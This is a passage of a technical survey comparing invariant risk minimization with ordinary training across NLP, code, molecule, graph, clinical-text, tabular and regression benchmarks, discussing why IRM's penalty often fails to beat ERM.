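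### Why the advantage shrank

This is partly because ERM does much better on real text. In the letter task, the added letter predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average, while the true rule does so only 75% of the time because of label noise. On SNLI, by contrast, a BERT model trained without markers is right about 90% of the time and the marker 80%, so ERM is less likely to rely on the marker. Label noise made a similar difference in the tests on news articles and book reviews.

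IRMv1 also does not completely remove the model's reliance on the marker. When the marker is always wrong, the model trained without markers still reaches 88.9%. ERM scores 9.8 points lower, and IRMv1 recovers a little under half of that gap.

For the natural biases, Dranker and colleagues found that human annotators agreed much less often about the misaligned examples in SNLI than about the others. This would be expected if a confident wrong guess sometimes means that the label is doubtful. Even an unbiased model would therefore score lower on these examples. Constructing the environments this way may also have hurt IRMv1 directly. An environment with 30% misaligned examples has noisier labels than one with 10%, so the relation between the sentences' meaning and the label also differs slightly between environments, and the penalty discourages the model from using that relation.

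IRMv1 also needs a larger share of misaligned examples to beat ERM when the biases are natural. In a mixture of aligned and misaligned SNLI examples, that share must exceed about 71%, compared with between 4% and 36% in the tests with planted shortcuts on a frozen language model. Including unbiased examples would raise the 71% threshold, since IRMv1 is less accurate than ERM on those too.

Dranker and colleagues also used two test sets that other researchers had designed to expose these shortcuts. IRMv1 did no better than ERM on RevisedPremises, which they used to test for hypothesis bias, and did worse on HANS, which they used to test for overlap bias. They suggest that the biases in these sets differ from those in training. Another of their findings may explain the HANS result more directly. IRMv1 improved on entailment pairs with little overlap but got slightly worse on non-entailment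 pairs with high overlap, where word overlap misleads a model into predicting entailment.

### Prevalence, strength and sample size

Dranker and colleagues distinguish the strength of a bias from its prevalence. Strength is how often the shortcut gives the right label when it is present, and prevalence is the share of examples that contain it. Prevalence is 100% in Colored MNIST because every image has a colour. In the main experiments on natural biases, prevalence averaged 82% for hypothesis bias and 52% for overlap bias.

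IRMv1's accuracy on misaligned examples rose with the shortcut's prevalence, and with planted markers it overtook ERM's only at high prevalence. The penalty's formula suggests a reason. If the model is well calibrated on the examples without the shortcut, halving the prevalence halves each environment's derivative, which cuts the squared penalty to a quarter. The loss that the model saves by using the shortcut only halves, so the penalty weight has to double to have the same effect.

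A stronger bias hurt ERM more than IRMv1. With planted markers, IRMv1's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the markers became more reliable in training, while ERM's fell. With the natural biases, most IRMv1 runs were much more accurate than ERM when the bias was strong, but IRMv1's accuracy also declined and some of its runs failed altogether.

Sample size mattered most for the natural biases. In the main experiments, the training sets had about 305,000 examples for hypothesis bias and 245,000 for overlap bias. When the researchers trained on fewer examples, ERM did better than IRMv1 on small samples, and for overlap bias IRMv1 was ahead only at the largest size. With planted markers, IRMv1 matched or beat ERM at every size, though its results became less stable as the sample shrank.

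The failed runs had near-chance accuracy on training and validation data, which Dranker and colleagues attribute to collapse to a null representation. A user could detect and discard these runs without test data. The researchers included them in their averages, which therefore somewhat understate what a careful user would get from IRMv1.

### Reviewers, repositories and scaffolds

Four of the ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh et al., 2020) contain no images. Two are text datasets, where the tasks are to predict the star rating of an Amazon review and to detect toxic comments on news articles (CivilComments). In Py150, the task is to predict the next token in Python code. In OGB-MolPCBA, it is to predict the results of 128 laboratory tests from a molecule's structure. The environments in OGB-MolPCBA are scaffolds, which are clusters of molecules with a similar structure.

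| Task | Training environments | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5,008 reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| CivilComments | Groups by mention of eight identities | Lowest true positive or true negative rate in any group | 56.0 | 66.3 |
| Py150 | More than 5,300 repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | More than 40,000 scaffolds | Average precision over the 128 tests | 27.2 | 15.6 |

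IRM is less accurate than ordinary training on three of the four tasks, all of which use test data from reviewers, repositories or scaffolds that are absent from training. Koh and colleagues chose the penalty weight and the stopping point on a separate validation set, whose distribution shift is similar to the test set's but distinct from it. This rule suits IRM better than validation on the training environments, and unlike the rule used for the original Colored MNIST experiment, it doesn't use the test data. The selection rule is therefore not a good explanation for IRM's results here.

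IRM does surprisingly worse than ERM on molecules. A very small penalty weight makes IRM almost identical to ERM, so a well-tuned IRM should rarely do much worse. All three methods that used the scaffold labels did worse than ERM on this task. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, reached only 17.9, and group DRO reached 22.4. How the experimenters handled 40,000 environments, such as how they drew the batches, may therefore explain part of IRM's gap. According to the WILDS website, many molecules also lack results for some of the tests, which leaves even fewer labels for estimating each scaffold's derivative.

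Koh and colleagues deliberately picked datasets on which ERM does much worse out of distribution, but this drop is not evidence that ERM relies on a shortcut. On molecules, ERM's average precision is 34.4 when the training and test sets are random splits of one pool, and 27.2 when the test molecules have new scaffolds. Unfamiliar structures alone could cause that difference. If a molecule's structure largely determines its assay result, the shift is mainly covariate shift, and IRM can improve little on ERM even in theory.

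Reviewers probably differ in how their text relates to their ratings, since one may give four stars where another would give five. But if the same words go with different ratings for different reviewers, almost every useful feature violates IRM's constraint, and it's unclear what an invariant predictor would keep. Koh and colleagues identify no particular shortcut that predicts ratings for some reviewers but not others.

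Another problem with code is that the input often reveals its environment. IRM compares expected labels only at feature values that occur in more than one environment, so a piece of code that mentions a class found in only one repository has nothing to be compared with. In the extreme case where the input always identifies its environment, the ERM predictor satisfies IRM's constraint exactly, because it can be optimal in each environment separately. IRM and ERM then have the same solution, even if it works badly in a new repository.

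### The gain on toxic comments

CivilComments is the only one of the four tasks with a documented shortcut, in which classifiers learn to associate mentions of certain groups with toxicity. It is also the task on which IRM beats ERM by 10 points. But Koh and colleagues attribute this gain to how their program sampled the training data. It sampled comments from the minority group more often when training IRM, but not when training ERM.

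Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer comparison in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, using the same resampling for IRM and one version of ERM. They trained BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI, and grouped the examples by label and by whether the shortcut (an identity term or a negation word) was present. The table gives accuracy in the worst group. The CivilComments figures are not comparable with those of Koh and colleagues, because the groups differ.

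| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, balanced by label | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| ERM, balanced by label and shortcut | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| IRM, balanced by label and shortcut | 67.5 | 71.7 |

Balancing the shortcut as well as the label raises ERM's worst-group accuracy by 12.8 and 4.5 points, and the IRM penalty adds no further improvement. IRM's accuracy averaged over all groups is slightly higher than ERM's on MultiNLI (79.6% against 78.2%) but 3 points lower on CivilComments. The researchers who ran the comparison were promoting a third method, which scored higher than both, but they had no obvious reason to favour ERM over IRM.

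The way these environments are defined gives a plausible explanation. On CivilComments, the environments are split by an annotation of whether a comment mentions a given identity, and those mentions are the shortcut. The model can read the mention in the text, so the input again reveals the environment. IRM could detect the shortcut only if each environment contained comments with and without the mention, and the mention predicted toxicity better in some environments than in others. Environments defined by news site or year might meet both conditions.

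### Graph and molecule benchmarks

GOOD, a benchmark for models that take graphs as input, separates two kinds of shift that real scaffolds may mix. Its covariate splits change the inputs, and its concept splits change the relation between a feature and the label. The scores on GOOD's *Leaderboard*, as of June 2026, are averages over ten runs, with models selected on a validation set from outside the training distribution. On two molecule datasets, HIV and PCBA, IRM and ERM differ by less than 0.8 points in seven of eight comparisons, which is within the spread between runs. The eighth has no score for IRM because it underfitted badly. On ZINC, a regression task on molecules, IRM has a higher error than ERM in all four splits, including one where the errors are 0.70 and 0.23.

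IRM scored 11.6 points below ERM on PCBA's family of 128 laboratory tests in WILDS, but it stays within half a point of ERM on GOOD's scaffold splits of the same family. This supports the suspicion that the training set-up contributed heavily to the earlier loss. The smaller gap may also mean only that GOOD's wider search over settings ended with a weak penalty.

IRM's one clear success on the leaderboard is on text. GOOD turns movie-review sentences from SST-2 into graphs and uses sentence length as the shifting feature. When the relation between length and sentiment changes, IRM reaches 77.5% and ERM 72.9%, and none of the other methods exceeds 74.6%. When only the distribution of lengths changes, IRM and ERM are within 0.3 points of each other. The theory predicts this pattern, which resembles the earlier result with length as a shortcut in plot descriptions. But IRM doesn't always help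 when the relation changes. On the concept split of GOOD's graph version of coloured digits, IRM scores 42.7% and ERM 42.9%. In the HIV split where IRM underfitted, three methods designed for graphs score 73 to 74, compared with 62 for ERM, so it was possible to improve on ERM there.

### When the source of a text predicts its label

Hospital notes often come from several sources, and some sources contain far more positive cases than others. If a classifier recognises the source from its style or abbreviations, it can use the source to guess the label, and it will fail when the proportions change. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this provenance shift and provide software to simulate it. In their tests, the positive rate in one source was about four times that in the other, which works out to 20% and 80% when there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples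 and of texts from each source. They swapped these proportions at test time.

They tried 16 random settings for each method, picked the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and repeated it with five random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on the swapped data.

| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death, from hospital notes | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
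| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 |

Upsampling repeats examples from the rarer combinations of source and label, and downsampling discards examples from the more common ones. Both remove the correlation between source and label before ordinary training. On average, IRM gains about 2 points over ERM, and downsampling gains 8. Results were similar on three further datasets, where the "source" was a patient's sex, a racial group or a genre of text. Choosing a better time to stop training did not fix ERM's poor performance, even when the swapped data was available for making that choice.

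Tan and colleagues want a prediction that is independent of the source given the label, and they include IRM among the methods that might achieve this. IRM instead requires the label to be independent of the source given the features, and the two conditions conflict when the sources have different positive rates. As with plot descriptions when the mix of genres changes, a phrase that is equally strong evidence in both sources then implies a different probability of a positive label in each, so a predictor based on the phrase alone violates IRM's constraint. A predictor that also recognises the source can give the correct probability in each, which satisfies the constraint and brings the scalar penalty to zero. With these environments, IRM therefore permits the shortcut and penalises the feature that would still work after the swap.

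Downsampling avoids this conflict, but it needs enough examples of every combination of source and label. Tan and colleagues warn that getting them becomes very difficult with hundreds of rare categories, such as uncommon illnesses. They also tested only two sources at a time and a single direction of shift. For IRM to have a real chance of working on such data, each environment would need to contain notes from both sources. The environments could be two years in which the clinics' positive rates differed by different amounts. The source would then predict the label more strongly in one year than in the other, just as the strength of the planted markers varied between environments in SNLI.

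## Tabular classification in TableShift and tests of causal features

Researchers can look for stable predictors in a table by training on all the columns with the IRM penalty. Because each column has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure, they can instead choose the likely causes of the label by hand and drop the other columns. On public data about health, work, education and voting, neither approach has done better than ordinary training on every column.

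### Fifteen tasks and nineteen methods

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 tasks with yes-or-no labels. The data sources include census and health surveys, election studies, intensive care records, home equity loans and an online tutoring system. The smallest task has about 8,300 examples and the largest 5.9 million. Each task leaves part of the population out of the training data. For example, a model might be trained to predict voting from surveys in the rest of the United States and then tested on respondents from the South.

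Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which well-tuned models lost accuracy in the new environment. If a task had no obvious split, they held out each candidate environment in turn and looked for the one where tree-based models lost the most accuracy. When they split the sepsis data by hospital, tuned models lost no accuracy, so they instead trained on intensive care stays of up to 47 hours and tested on longer ones.

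The 19 methods tested include a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network trained by ERM, and three kinds of gradient-boosted trees. Gradient-boosted trees, of which CatBoost is a popular version, add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They are often the strongest models for tables, but anyone who chooses IRM can't use them, because its penalty needs a model whose predictions change smoothly with its parameters.

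Gardner and colleagues ran 100 tuning trials for each method on each task, then selected the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. This is the usual selection rule, but it does not suit IRM.

IRM needs at least two training environments, which rules out five tasks. A sixth, predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly, has about 700 schools in its training data, and Gardner and colleagues considered it impractical to run methods that use environment labels on it. That leaves nine tasks, including diabetes, for which the paper gives an IRM result even though it describes the training set as a single group, white non-Hispanic people.

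### IRM against the plain network and the trees

Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, in-distribution and then in the test environment. The last column gives the accuracy of predicting the more common training label for everyone, which can be calculated from the published label frequencies.

| Task | Test environment | IRM | MLP | CatBoost | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low college completion rate | Certain types of college | 87.9 / 74.6 | 94.7 / 84.5 | 95.7 / 88.5 | 87.3 / 68.9 |
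| Diabetes | All other ethnic groups | 87.3 / 82.6 | 87.7 / 83.2 | 87.7 / 83.3 | 87.3 / 82.6 |
| Food stamps | East South Central states | 81.2 / 79.5 | 84.1 / 81.5 | 84.9 / 82.5 | 80.9 / 78.0 |
| Hospital readmission | Emergency room admissions | 59.5 / 55.0 | 64.8 / 61.2 | 65.9 / 61.8 | 58.4 / 50.6 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 91.5 / 87.6 | 91.2 / 87.7 | 93.4 / 89.2 | 91.5 / 87.6 |
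| Long intensive care stay | Medicare patients | 60.1 / 54.4 | 59.9 / 54.4 | 71.0 / 67.4 | 60.2 / 54.4 |
| Income | New England | 75.6 / 69.9 | 82.8 / 81.3 | 83.2 / 81.4 | 67.9 / 60.2 |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 96.6 / 94.8 | 97.3 / 96.0 | 97.3 / 96.2 | 96.6 / 94.8 |
| Voting | The South | 80.4 / 75.8 | 89.2 / 86.0 | 88.3 / 85.5 | 80.4 / 75.4 |
| Average | | 80.0 / 74.9 | 83.5 / 79.5 | 85.3 / 81.8 | 78.9 / 72.5 |

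IRM doesn't beat the MLP in the test environment on any of the nine tasks. Its average accuracy there is 4.6 points lower than the MLP's and 6.8 points lower than CatBoost's. Its accuracy also drops more between the two tests, by 5.1 points compared with 4.0 for the MLP and 3.5 for CatBoost.

In the test environments, IRM's accuracy is only 2.4 points higher than that of always predicting the majority label, compared with 7.0 points for the MLP and 9.3 for CatBoost. On diabetes, unemployment and both intensive care tasks, IRM is within 0.1 points of this baseline. Its scores may have shrunk towards zero there, as in penalty collapse, but accuracy alone can't show this, because any constant score that favours the common label, however small, would give the same accuracy.

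IRM ties with the MLP on the two intensive care tasks, which is not evidence that IRM's penalty helps. CatBoost predicts long stays 13 points more accurately than either network. On data with thousands of columns and fewer than 9,000 training patients, the type of model evidently matters more than the penalty.

On income, voting and college completion, IRM scores about 10 points or more below ERM. Neither a shift that changes only the inputs nor a lack of training environments explains this gap, because in theory IRM should roughly match ERM in both cases.

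IRM's low accuracy on the training environments suggests a problem with training. Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy should favour very small penalty weights, which make IRM nearly the same as ERM. Yet after 100 trials, the selected IRM model is 8.8 points below the MLP on voting even in-distribution. Gardner and colleagues took their search ranges for IRM and similar methods from DomainBed, the image benchmark, because they knew of no earlier use of these methods on tabular data. Those ranges may have been wrong for tables. Repeating the tuning with new random seeds hardly changed the results for five ordinary models, but they did not repeat it for IRM. The table is therefore better evidence of how IRM performs with settings borrowed from DomainBed than of the best it could do.

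### Predicting income in New England

In the income task, models predict whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000. The training set contains 1.26 million people from nine regions in the American Community Survey, and the OOD test set has 75,911 people from New England. About 32% of people in the in-distribution test set earn at least that much, compared with 40% in New England.

| Method | Training regions | New England | Drop |
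|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 67.9 | 60.2 | 7.7 |
| REx | 71.4 | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| IRM | 75.6 | 69.9 | 5.7 |
| CORAL | 81.7 | 79.1 | 2.6 |
| DANN | 81.5 | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Group DRO | 82.7 | 81.3 | 1.4 |
| MLP | 82.8 | 81.3 | 1.5 |
| CatBoost | 83.2 | 81.4 | 1.8 |

IRM classifies about 8,650 fewer New Englanders correctly than the MLP does. The gap is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% interval around each New England figure is about 0.3 points either way.

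The MLP scores only 1.5 points lower in New England than in the training regions, so removing that drop completely, without lowering performance elsewhere, would add just 1.5 points. IRM scores 7.2 points lower than the MLP in the training regions. Across all nine tasks, removing the MLP's average drop would add 4.0 points, but IRM scores 3.5 points lower in-distribution before any benefit.

The 11-point loss again appears to come from training rather than invariance. Nastl and Hardt (2024) reused the task in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* and list state of residence among its inputs. A person's state determines their region, so this input reveals the environment and the ERM predictor can already satisfy IRM's constraint, as with code repositories. Without that input, regional wage differences could explain the loss, because the same job and education would imply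 a different chance of earning $56,000 in each region, and the penalty would then count against columns that are still very useful in New England.

### When a smaller drop is not a gain

Gardner and colleagues call the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy the shift gap. They found weak evidence that robustness methods narrow this gap, but the methods did so by lowering in-distribution accuracy rather than raising out-of-distribution accuracy.

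DANN trains a network's features so that a second network can't tell which environment an example came from. On the income task, the gap between its accuracy in the training regions and in New England is 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the MLP. DANN's gap is smaller because it is 1.3 points less accurate than the MLP in the training regions. It is also 0.1 points less accurate in New England, so the smaller gap doesn't mean better predictions there.

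Even IRM's narrower gap arises only because the averages cover different tasks. In the paper's summary, IRM's accuracy falls by 5.1 points on average and the MLP's by 7.1. But the MLP's average includes the tutoring data, on which IRM was not run and the MLP's accuracy falls from 93.3% to 58.3% in new schools. On the nine tasks they share, the MLP's average gap is 4.0 points, and none of the seven methods that use environment labels has a smaller one.

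The paper's main positive finding is that OOD accuracy correlates with in-distribution accuracy, at 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving a model on familiar data will probably improve it on new data too. But part of the correlation arises because some tasks are easier than others. Nearly everyone in the unemployment data has the same label, so every sensible method scores high on both tests, while no method exceeds 66% on either test for hospital readmission. These differences between tasks would produce a strong correlation even if the choice of method made no difference.

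The pattern mostly holds within the nine tasks, where IRM is usually lowest on both tests and CatBoost usually highest. It does not hold for the home equity loans, where many methods score 74.5% in-distribution, exactly the score from giving all applicants the same label, and then 43.1% on applicants with worse credit estimates. CatBoost scores slightly lower in-distribution, at 72.7%, but 58.2% on the riskier applicants. The in-distribution test has only 278 applicants, so the ranking there means little, but choosing a model by it would have meant scoring 15 points below CatBoost on the riskier applicants.

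### Changes in label frequency

The shift gap also tends to be larger when the label's frequency changes more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The label's frequency changes most in the public health insurance task, which trains on people without disabilities and tests on people with disabilities. Public insurance covers 22% of the first group and 64% of the second. CatBoost's accuracy falls from 81.4% to 69.0% on this task.

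Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the change in how common each label is. A model that gives everyone the same label loses one point of accuracy for every percentage point by which that label becomes rarer. But disabled people can also qualify for public insurance on grounds that don't apply to others, so the same age and income probably imply a different chance of coverage. IRM could not correct for such a change in the relation between inputs and label, because the training data contain only one of the two groups.

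The four TableShift tasks with the largest changes in label frequency are public insurance, home equity loans, the tutoring data and college completion. TableShift tested IRM on only one of them, college completion, which limits what the benchmark can show about IRM. On that task, IRM's accuracy fell by 13.3 points and the MLP's by 10.2.

It is harder to tell how often the relation between inputs and labels changes. Gardner and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing a trained network's internal features between environments. Their formula doesn't use the labels, so it responds to changed inputs and can miss a changed relation altogether. It correlates almost perfectly (0.99) with their separate measure of change in the inputs, but this isn't very informative either, because two points determine the result. On both measures, the two intensive care tasks have values in the tens of billions,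 and no other task exceeds 14 million. Gardner and colleagues suggest, as an exploratory finding, that changed inputs may cause most of the gap that label frequencies don't explain, but I would be reluctant to rely on that.

### Sorting columns into causes and effects

IRM is meant to find features with a stable relation to the label, and causal theory suggests that the label's direct causes have this property. Nastl and Hardt tested that idea on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They sorted the columns by consulting research literature, government sources and a medical practitioner.

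A column counts as causal if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences it. The wider "arguably causal" group adds columns whose influence on the label is plausible but uncertain, and columns where influence runs both ways. Anti-causal columns are effects of the label. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 columns are causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal group has 17 columns, which include those four and others such as obesity, diet and exercise. A poor diet can lead to diabetes, but a diagnosis can also make people eat better. The six anti-causal columns include high blood pressure, high cholesterol and stroke.

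Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each group of columns, with 50 tuning trials per method, and selected models by in-distribution accuracy, as in TableShift. Using all the columns gave the highest accuracy in-distribution and OOD on all 16 tasks, within error bars. The arguably causal columns came next and the causal ones last. On seven tasks, models with only the causal columns did little more than predict the majority label.

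Using only the causal columns did not reduce the drop in accuracy either. On seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the columns. Models trained on the causal columns had the smaller drop on one task, predicting death in hospital, but only because they predicted the majority label.

Effects of the label also helped, improving OOD accuracy on all five tasks when added to the causal columns. On their own, they predicted about as well as a constant in-distribution and did extremely badly OOD on two of the tasks. An effect is a spurious feature only if its relation to the label changes. If diabetes raises blood pressure in every ethnic group, for example, then blood pressure is a stable clue to diabetes even though it is an effect.

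### How large a shift has to be

The theory guarantees that causal predictors have the lowest worst-case error when the other variables can change by any amount, provided the data include all the direct causes. After a moderate change, other predictors may have lower error.

The small model from Arjovsky's thesis shows how much room this leaves. There $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2 = \beta Y + \text{noise}$ is an effect. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ in training and that $X_1$ has mean zero everywhere. The best predictor from both inputs is $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, with a squared error of 0.5, while the causal predictor $X_1$ has an error of 1. If $\beta$ takes a new value $b$ in the test environment, the first predictor's error becomes

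$$1.5 - 1.5\,b + 0.5\,b^2,$$

and the causal predictor's stays at 1. The causal predictor wins only if $b$ is below 0.38 or above 2.62. So the effect's strength can fall by 60% or more than double before it would have been better to ignore $X_2$. Nastl and Hardt ran simulations of this kind and also found that causal features did best only after a strong shift.

They suggest another reason why all the columns work so well. If the environments are reweightings of one another and the weights depend only on the inputs, the best classifier in one is also the best in the rest. This is another case of covariate shift. The most accurate prediction can also stay the same when the probabilities differ between environments. If a certain kind of worker has a 70% chance of a high income in one region and 80% in another, "high income" is the best guess in both, although the difference violates IRM's constraint.

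### IRM and its relatives on the same tasks

Eight of the tasks had at least two training environments with enough data for IRM. Nastl and Hardt also tried four related methods on these tasks: REx, IRM with the information bottleneck, AND-Mask and CausIRL. None of them improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal columns in any of the eight tasks. They typically performed between standard models trained on the causal columns and standard models trained on the arguably causal ones. On three tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a causal selection.

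Nastl and Hardt suggest that IRM may perform like models trained on only the causal columns because it found a similar representation, or because both predict poorly. The second explanation seems more likely. In TableShift, IRM was only as accurate as always predicting the majority label on four of nine tasks, and models with only the causal columns often did the same. Two models that always predict the majority label have the same accuracy even if they learned different representations.

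Invariant causal prediction, the statistical procedure that inspired IRM, did no better. It returned causes on only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. PC, a classic algorithm for finding causal graphs, returned causes on four of 14 tasks, but it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is clearly a result.

### Objections to the causal sorting

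Nastl and Hardt could have put some columns in the wrong group, so they also tested removing single columns from the causal group and adding single columns to the arguably causal one. They tried 500 random subsets of columns per task as well. Hardly any subset significantly beat the full set. The exceptions were all in the tutoring data, where the random subsets that did better all lacked the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That column is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly, so the better results without it don't support using only causal features.

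Missing causes are a more serious problem. The theory requires all the direct causes, and no survey records everything that leads to diabetes. The relation between diabetes and just education, former smoking, sex and marital status need not stay the same in another ethnic group. The strict selection also keeps very few columns on some tasks, such as 5 of 7,491 for the intensive care data, so its poor accuracy there was predictable. The wider group avoids some of these problems, but it mixes causes with columns that the label also influences.

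*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the relation between several supposedly causal columns and the label changes across domains, and that Nastl and Hardt didn't test for this before including them. Many non-causal columns are stable, so it is unsurprising that models with all the columns do better. On this view, the experiments show that the assumptions of causal theory fail on these datasets, not that causal predictors generalise badly when those assumptions hold.

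Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are probably unrealistic for such tables. They add that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes may improve teaching in Tennessee but do much less in California.

The objection also doesn't explain IRM's results, because IRM doesn't use a list of causes that could be wrong. If the tables contain many stable non-causal columns, IRM should have kept them and performed nearly as well as the models with all the columns. Instead, it did no better than the models that lacked them.

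Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. They suggest two promising cases: predicting deaths in hospital when the clinical information system changes, and using hospital records to decide which pneumonia patients can safely stay at home. The pneumonia model learns from patients who received hospital care, and a patient who did well because of that care may do badly without it. The relation between a patient's condition and the risk of death would then change sharply. IRM could detect this only if the training hospitals already differed in how they treated such patients.

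## Tabular and time-series regression in Wild-Tab and drilling data

The earliest theorems about IRM concern regression, where the label is a number, but most tests of IRM on real data use classification. In regression, the scalar penalty also depends on the label's units, a practical problem that doesn't arise with TableShift's yes-or-no labels.

### Noise, units and the scalar penalty

Suppose $Y = k_eX + \text{noise}$ in environment $e$, where $X$ has a mean square of 1 and the noise is independent of it. For the predictor $aX$, with half the squared error as the loss, the derivative in the scalar penalty is $a(a - k_e)$. In the first environment, $k_e = 1$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens when a second environment differs from the first.

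| Difference in the second environment | Predictor | Derivative, first | Derivative, second | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise three times as large | $X$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs and targets ten times as large | $1.1X$ | 0.11 | 11 | 121 |
| Target twice as large for the same input | $1.5X$ | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.1 |

Noise cancels out of the derivative, so the right predictor still has a penalty of zero, but noise makes the derivative harder to estimate. With 128 examples, the derivative's standard error is 0.09 in the first environment and 0.27 in the second.

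In the second row, the predictions are 10% too large in both environments, but the second environment contributes 10,000 times as much to the penalty. If the environments were a small boat and a large ship, the penalty, and therefore what counts as invariant, would depend almost entirely on the large ship.

The third case is the most harmful because the same input implies a different target in each environment. ERM fits a compromise of $1.5X$. Under IRM, only the null predictor has zero penalty, and the best solution jumps close to it once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, reaching about $0.03X$ at $\lambda = 10$. Dividing each environment's target by its typical size would remove the conflict, but one would have to know that size in advance for a new environment.

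Changing the units in all environments also changes the penalty's weight relative to the squared error. Expressing power in kilowatts instead of megawatts multiplies the squared error by a million and the penalty by a trillion, so a $\lambda$ of 1 in kilowatts has the same effect as a $\lambda$ of 1,000,000 in megawatts.

Even the zero point of the target's scale affects the penalty, because the penalty measures only whether multiplying the predictions by a constant would reduce the error. If a model predicts every temperature one degree too high in a place that averages 15 °C, the derivative is 16 in degrees Celsius and 289 in kelvin. If the scale's zero is one degree above the local average, the derivative is 0 and the penalty does not detect the error. Standardising the target puts the values in a sensible range, but the penalty still depends on how far each environment's average is from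 the overall average.

### Ships and weather in Wild-Tab

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compares ERM with nine other training methods on three large regression tables. Two concern the power that cargo ships use, with measurements for every minute over four years; one is synthetic and the other comes from real ships. Each has about 550,000 rows and ten input features. The third table has 4.4 million rows and 123 weather features, and the task is to predict the air temperature two metres above the ground.

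Kolesnikov split each table by time into training, validation and test periods, then divided the validation and test periods into familiar and shifted conditions. The conditions are four ranges of wind speed in the ship data, from under 9 knots to 19 knots and above, and climate types such as tropical or polar in the weather data. Both tests therefore use a different period from training, but only the out-of-distribution test also changes the conditions.

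All ten methods trained a multilayer perceptron, with layers 64 units wide for the ship data and 512 for the weather data. Kolesnikov tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the search three times. He selected the model with the lowest average error on the shifted part of the validation data, which should suit IRM better than TableShift's selection rule.

The table gives the mean absolute error on the test data, in kilowatts for the ships and degrees Celsius for the weather, with the reported spread.

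| Dataset | ERM, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | ERM, out-of-distribution | IRM, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, synthetic | 875 ± 12 | 871 ± 10 | 932 ± 16 | 934 ± 20 |
| Ships, real | 996 ± 35 | 1,024 ± 14 | 1,576 ± 133 | 1,782 ± 168 |
| Weather | 1.353 ± 0.024 | 1.348 ± 0.048 | 1.741 ± 0.008 | 1.737 ± 0.016 |

IRM and ERM perform almost equally well on the synthetic ship data and the weather data. On the real ship data, IRM's out-of-distribution error is 206 kW (13%) higher than ERM's. This difference exceeds either method's spread but not the two spreads combined, which come to about 214 kW. The in-distribution difference on the real ship data is 28 kW, which exceeds IRM's spread but not ERM's.

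In theory, IRM and ordinary training should tie on the ship data if the wind measurement that defines the split is also an input, because the split then produces covariate shift, apart from changes over time. The tie could also come from weak penalties. Kolesnikov drew $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 for targets in both kilowatts and degrees, so the penalty's relative strength would differ greatly between them unless the program standardised the targets. He also drew the length of the phase before the full penalty from 1 to 10,000 iterations, but reports only 100 iterations of training. If both numbers count the same steps, about half the IRM trials ended before the full penalty applied.

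### Does anything beat ERM?

Kolesnikov concludes that "no algorithm outperforms ERM by a significant margin", and his main comparison supports this. The best out-of-distribution result on the synthetic ships is CORAL's 916 kW, which is 16 kW below ERM's but within the combined spread. The best results on the other two datasets are even harder to distinguish from ERM's.

His appendix contains an exception. It repeats the comparison with FT-Transformer, a more elaborate network for tables, and with models selected on familiar validation data only:

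| Dataset | ERM, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | ERM, out-of-distribution | IRM, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, synthetic | 769 ± 2 | 817 ± 5 | 1,077 ± 3 | 954 ± 23 |
| Ships, real | 681 ± 15 | 907 ± 17 | 2,208 ± 163 | 1,690 ± 163 |
| Weather | 1.292 ± 0.012 | 1.336 ± 0.001 | 1.754 ± 0.024 | 1.744 ± 0.017 |

IRM beats ERM out of distribution on both ship datasets, by 11% and 23%, and both differences clearly exceed the combined spread. The claim is therefore too broad to describe the whole benchmark.

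I doubt that invariance explains these gains, though. IRM fits familiar conditions less closely here, and on the ship data a looser fit tends to help under new conditions even without a penalty. On the real ships, the plain network trained with ERM has errors of 619 kW in-distribution and 2,253 kW out of distribution when the model is selected on familiar data, and 996 kW and 1,576 kW when it is selected on shifted data. IRM's errors of 907 kW and 1,690 kW seem to reflect a similar tradeoff. On the synthetic ships, DANN and another method that matches feature distributions did slightly better than IRM with this network, although neither compares how features relate to the target across conditions.

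Someone following the selection rule would also have rejected FT-Transformer and missed this result. On both ship datasets, IRM had a higher error on in-distribution validation data with FT-Transformer than with any of the other three networks tried.

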